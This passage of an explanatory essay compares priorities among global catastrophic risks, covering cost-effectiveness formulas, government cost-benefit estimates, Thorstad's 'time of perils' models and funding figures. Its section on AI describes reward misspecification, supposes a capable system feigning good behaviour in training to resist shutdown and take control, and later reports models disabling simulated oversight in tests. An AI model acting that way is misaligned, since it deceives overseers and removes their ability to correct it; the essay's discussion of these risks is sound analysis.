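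A combined assessment can easily mix upper bounds with best guesses. Eighty years without a nuclear exchange give an upper bound on the yearly chance of one, while a panel's median estimate of AI risk is a best guess. Adding upper bounds gives an upper bound on the total risk, but adding an upper bound to a best guess gives a number that is neither.

A range can also show a disagreement that an average would hide. If half of a panel accepts Ord's 10% for AI and the other half prefers 0.4%, the average of their totals is about 13%, which nobody on the panel believes. Reporting "9% or 18%, depending on AI" shows readers which question to investigate.

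Scenario sets are the best of the three for showing interactions. An assessor writes several detailed, consistent accounts of the future and asks what would happen in each. One scenario might combine 3°C of warming, hostile great powers and widespread use of AI in nuclear command, while another has the same warming but cooperative powers. The assessor does not have to estimate 31 probabilities, and planners can look for measures that help in every scenario.

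A vivid story can seem more likely than it is. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Adding details to a scenario can make it more convincing even though it makes the scenario less probable. A related problem arose in climate research, where many papers treated RCP8.5, an extreme scenario, as the expected future.

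Scenario sets also grow quickly. Two uncertain conditions with two possible states each make four scenarios, which a committee can discuss in a day, but five such conditions make 32. Scenario writers must therefore decide which conditions matter most, and an interaction they overlook will be missing from every scenario.

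## How priority among the threats has been argued

People who agree on the size of every risk can still disagree about which one to work on first. A foundation with another million dollars to spend needs to know what the money would achieve, which may be very little against an enormous risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

Suppose a sum of money could cut either a 0.1% risk of extinction by one hundredth or a 3% risk by one ten-thousandth. The first option removes 0.001 percentage points of risk (0.1% × 0.01) and the second removes 0.0003 (3% × 0.0001). Spending on the smaller risk therefore removes more than three times as much risk, even though the other is thirty times as large.

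### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Foundations influenced by effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, often judge problems by three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. The value of the next dollar is their product:

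good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last term is neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million budget by 10%, but a $10 billion budget by only 0.01%. If each doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of the risk, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the risk divided by current spending. A dollar would then do twice as much good against a 0.1% risk that gets $100 million a year as against a 10% risk that gets $20 billion.

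That assumption is often wrong. A field may be small because good researchers have looked at it and found nothing that works. A treaty inspectorate with a tenth of the staff it needs may achieve nothing.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a simulation study in the journal *Risks*, recommends paying more attention to the dominant risk. If the largest risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next largest is 1 in 10 billion, cutting the first by a tenth reduces the total risk more than halving all the others. This holds whenever the largest risk is more than five times all the others combined. But Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, and a difference in the cost of reducing each risk could easily outweigh that.

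### The case for each threat

People who would put AI first think it is the largest and fastest-growing risk, and that there may be only one chance to get it right. Shulman and Thornley sketch the reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain outputs, but rewards that capture what they want are very hard to write. One system learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system still headed right.

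So far people have been able to shut down or retrain faulty AI systems. A much more capable system might work out that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal, and so behave well in training until it could resist. Nobody could correct a system that had already taken control, whereas the survivors of a pandemic could prepare better for the next one. Competition adds to the danger because the company that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to release a dangerous system.

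Tractability is the weakest part of this case. Nobody has good estimates of how much risk another million dollars of safety research would remove.

The case for biosecurity rests on a long list of known countermeasures. Shulman and Thornley recommend better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a network to look for new pathogens in waste water. These measures also work against natural outbreaks, so they could be worth the money even if nobody released an engineered pathogen. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad had a 1% chance of occurring each year, and better preparation cut this to 0.8%, the United States could spend up to $32 billion a year on preparation without losing money on average. But an attacker could design a pathogen to defeat known countermeasures,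 which would then help least against the worst attacks.

Advocates of work on nuclear war point out that thousands of nuclear weapons already exist and that leaders could use them today. Shulman and Thornley think it would be reckless to put the chance of nuclear war this century below 1%, and their own estimate for a full-scale war is about 3%. Some of the proposed measures are cheap, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and taking land-based missiles off high alert, which would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. Shulman and Thornley expect their whole list of nuclear measures to cost less than $10 billion over a decade. The obstacle is political, because treaties require rivals to agree. Experts also disagree about which measures would make war less likely.

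Supporters of climate action base their case on the near-certainty of harm. Warming is already killing people, and carbon dioxide emitted during a delay will keep warming the planet for centuries. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) would ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and what else might go wrong, rather than whether it is an existential risk. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a solar flare then stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would return very quickly.

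The usual objection to prioritizing climate change is that it is far less neglected than the other threats. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. But much of that money paid for things like solar farms and electric cars, which investors and drivers also buy for other reasons. Very little goes to studying the worst cases or preparing for them, so a climate researcher can fairly call that work neglected.

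The case for prioritizing mirror life is unusual because prevention is easiest before the organism exists. No government has a mirror cell to give up, and no industry depends on one. If monitoring research and maintaining an international agreement cost $20 million a year, the total over ten years would be $200 million. Shulman and Thornley expect their full package of measures to reduce catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points for $400 billion. To be as cost-effective, the mirror-life agreement would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in two million.

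Even so, funders already refuse to pay for making mirror cells, and this may have removed most of the risk that an agreement could remove. An agreement might also fail to stop a determined government. Cremer and Kemp are more hopeful about giving up technologies in general. They cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. Armies had little to lose by giving up weather modification, and the same is probably true of mirror life.

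### What it costs to save a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the cost of preventing extinction by biological weapons with the cost of preventing smaller attacks. Their formula was

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the money spent, N is the number of such events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each would cost, and R is the share of the risk that the money removes.

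They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and maintaining them for a century. They assumed this would cut deaths from ordinary attacks by 20% but remove only 1% of the extinction risk. They counted extinction as a loss of 10¹⁶ life-years, equal to a population of 10 billion lasting a million years.

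Estimating N was the hardest part, so they did it in three ways:

| Basis for the extinction risk | Expected events per century | Cost per life-year, future people counted fully | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford conference survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
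| Death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Discounting gives a benefit less weight the further in the future it is. At 5% a year, a life-year saved a century from now counts less than 1% as much as one saved today.

Rich countries typically consider a medical treatment good value if it costs less than $100,000 per healthy life-year. Every row of the table meets that standard easily when future people count fully. With discounting, only the survey row does, so a health ministry that discounts the future in the usual way would have to rely on an informal poll, the weakest of these sources.

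The other estimates also contain guesses. For the second row, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a pandemic caused by research would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they took the past pattern, in which deadlier wars and attacks were rarer, and extended it to ones that kill more than 5 billion people, far more than any on record.

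Millett and Snyder-Beattie also concluded that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller attacks. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody would rebuild the world's health systems just to stop attacks that kill ten people. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of using those systems to treat ordinary illness. They acknowledge that small attacks can be prevented more cheaply, and recommend more research on the risks before anyone commits large sums.

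### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley wanted an argument that a democratic government could use, so they left the distant future out of their main calculation. They assessed a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters using the method US agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

The measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, and Shulman and Thornley allow for $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 5 billion people. Drawing mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade, and they judge that the package would lower this by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points (0.1 × 5/9). Across 330 million Americans, that is at least 181,500 lives saved in expectation.

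US agencies value such benefits by how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. With the less cautious assumptions that Shulman and Thornley prefer, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

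The result depends heavily on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend only as easy to achieve. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. If the true risk for the decade were 0.2%, the package would have to remove nearly a third of it to be worth the money. Forecasters who think such catastrophes are very unlikely could reasonably doubt that it would remove that much.

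The package does not divide its $320 billion in proportion to risk. About 94% would go to measures against pandemics and about 3% each to AI and nuclear weapons, although Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is the highest of the three. The waste-water network alone would cost more than $120 billion over the decade, while AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. A single ratio for the whole package also can't show whether each part is worth its cost.

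### How much the future is worth

The study in *Risks* counts everyone who might live in the next 1.6 million years, without discounting. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* simulates what would happen if people halved all the extinction risks they contribute to between 2026 and 2125. Over the range of risks that experts have suggested, humanity would last 35 to 49 years longer on average, or 296 to 412 billion life-years for a population of 8.4 billion.

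Simple arithmetic explains why the gain is so small for a study that looks so far ahead. If the yearly risk is R, halving it for a century prevents an extinction with a probability of about 50 × R, and humanity then survives for another 1/R years on average. Multiplying the two gives 50 years for any small R, because a higher risk raises the chance of preventing an extinction but shortens the future that is saved.

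The study's dollar figures are less useful. It gives two different ranges for the same benefit, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. The model also breaks down at any discount rate above 0.0001% a year, with some benefits becoming negative, so governments can't use it with ordinary rates.

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses similar reasoning in a broader challenge to longtermists, who think that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority. They often say that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but replies that a high risk makes prevention less valuable.

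In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth four centuries, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, so even removing all of it is worth only one century.

Longtermists usually answer that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", after which humanity might become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and much lower afterwards. The table gives this value in centuries of human life.

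| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has very high value only if the danger ends soon and the risk then becomes tiny. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. It makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

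Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He argues that the technologies that make this century dangerous will probably become more powerful, and that people who expect growing wisdom to reduce the risk rarely explain how it would do so a thousandfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on clean air. Thorstad replies that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology.

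The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a response to a related paper by Thorstad, argues that even a modest chance of lasting safety keeps the expected value of reducing the risk enormous. The table supports this. With a 10% chance that the bottom left cell is right and a 90% chance that the bottom right one is, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries (0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1), nearly all of it from the optimistic case. A commenter objected that the case for prevention then depends on an extra assumption, that some technology can make humanity almost immune to extinction. Another post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that the background risk may be far lower than Thorstad assumes, partly because most catastrophes would leave survivors.

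The two sides mainly disagree about how likely lasting safety is, and there is hardly any evidence on that. If Thorstad is right, preventing extinction is still very valuable, since a tenth of a century of human life is about 80 billion life-years. But the difference in harm between extinction and a disaster that kills a billion people is much smaller, which strengthens the case for nuclear war and climate change relative to AI. Some people who expect the time of perils to be short think advanced AI could end it if humans keep control, which would be another reason to put AI first. Thorstad sets that argument aside because it raises too many other questions about AI.

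### Should speculative probabilities steer money?

Cremer and Kemp argue that AI often ranks above climate change because less is known about AI. Measurements limit what anyone can plausibly say about warming, but speculation about a machine that does not exist yet has few such limits. They warn that a field "will end up writing science fiction" if it looks for a single hazard that could kill everyone.

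Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives can give a very implausible risk high priority. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that a strict calculation of expected value favors handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should have to pass a test of plausibility before it gets significant resources.

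Very low estimates can be just as speculative. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong. If a wrong argument would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

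The same correction lowers high estimates, but by a much smaller factor than the thousand by which it raised the low estimate in the physics example. If an argument puts the risk from AI at 10%, and there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really 0.4%, the combined estimate is 5.2%, about half the original.

A funder who ignores a risk because the estimates are uncertain treats it as if it were zero. Shulman and Thornley add that their estimates don't have to be accurate, since a risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify acting on it. This is a good argument for cheap measures, but it is less convincing for expensive ones, or for choosing between AI and nuclear war, where the sizes of the two risks matter.

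Since Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021, AI models have disabled simulated oversight and exceeded their instructions in tests, which makes parts of the AI scenario less speculative. Whether such behaviour could lead to extinction is still largely a matter of judgement.

### Who should decide?

Cremer and Kemp also object to the values behind much of the field. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being), strong longtermism, and the hope that humans will develop into more capable beings. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

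Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that it therefore puts extinction in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Most people would probably find that strange. In a 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp add that the approach fits the interests of elites who are contributing to the danger. They want a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about policy.

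Kent made a similar complaint about particle colliders. Scientists chosen by the people running the experiments had decided how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable, using personal criteria that might not match those of the public or of risk specialists.

One answer is that concern about extinction doesn't depend on techno-utopian values. Someone might hope that ordinary people will live on Earth for another 10,000 years, and give each of them a tenth of the weight of a person alive today. Those future lives would still count for as much as 1,000 years of the present population. This supports protecting humanity from extinction, but it doesn't settle how much the present generation should sacrifice to do so.

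Shulman and Thornley largely accept the democratic objection. They argue that a government committed to strong longtermism might build underground colonies, cut pensions and hold back useful technology for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Longtermists can reply that counting future people equally doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, just as counting foreigners equally doesn't. Shulman and Thornley would let cost-benefit analysis set most of the budget, because it reflects what citizens will pay for their own safety. They think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. Voters could then choose to pay for extras that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which people could rebuild civilisation.

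But cost-benefit analysis is only partly democratic, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have, and the main calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. Future people can't take part in a public vote, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with the wording of the question. A reasonable compromise is for specialists to estimate the risks and for the public to decide how much risk is acceptable and what to give up to reduce it.

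### Attention and money

Jehn and colleagues found that most of the literature on global catastrophic risk comes from the United States and Britain, and that a small number of authors write much of it. In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose while the number on every other topic, including the two largest, AI and climate change, stayed level or fell, probably because researchers switched to Covid-19. The count covers only documents that use the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", so it leaves out nearly all of climate science and much work on nuclear weapons.

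Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks. Even those who saw dramatic warnings about the future remained very concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

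A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites Hoes and Gilardi's study and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments can't support such a broad rule. They measured what people said soon after reading something, and a person can easily worry about two things at once, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi also compared concerns within AI, so their results don't show whether attention to AI comes at the expense of nuclear war or climate change.

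Extinction may not be the most effective subject for AI campaigns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and don't see themselves in stories about extinction. But people who worry about their jobs may support policies that do nothing to prevent a loss of control of AI.

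Spending figures are patchy and often old. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the funder Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to other work on global catastrophic risks. Not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, two economists cited in the *Risks* study, put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at about $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. Interest in AI safety has grown greatly since, so neither AI figure is a good guide to how neglected the field is now.

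The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In biosecurity, Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported in 2017 that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. But the US government was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security that year. Biosecurity can therefore look neglected or well funded, depending on whether the total includes spending on hospitals and vaccines or only on preventing weapons.

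### The case for spreading effort

Funders have a good reason to support work on several threats, because the best opportunities in any field usually go first. Suppose a foundation has $3 billion, and each successive billion would remove the following amounts of risk, in percentage points:

| | First billion | Second billion | Third billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
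| Nuclear war | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In an invented example, spending everything on AI reduces risk by 0.16 points, while spending a billion on each threat reduces it by 0.21. Splitting the money reduces risk more whenever returns fall quickly enough. A small donor whose money would hardly change the returns could still do best by choosing one threat.

Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to spread money across the threats. If every billion spent on AI removed 0.10 points of risk and every billion spent elsewhere removed less, AI would be the best choice on average even if the estimates were rough. But funding several fields keeps specialists employed in each, so a funder who later finds an estimate was wrong can change course quickly. Researchers' skills also differ, so an expert on missile treaties may be of little use in a virology laboratory.

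Some measures help against several threats, and their benefits don't depend on ranking those threats correctly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour tests that can detect any pathogen, and vaccine designs that scientists can quickly adapt, over defences against a single disease. They also argue that preventing arms races and wars between great powers would lower the risk from biological weapons. Preventing them would also lower nuclear risk and could give AI developers more time to be careful. Food reserves would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or several failed harvests.

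A food reserve does not prevent war, and neither food nor vaccines would help much against an AI system that had taken control. Safeguards can also create new dangers. Thorstad notes that Ord and others are wary of research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could push an asteroid towards the Earth.
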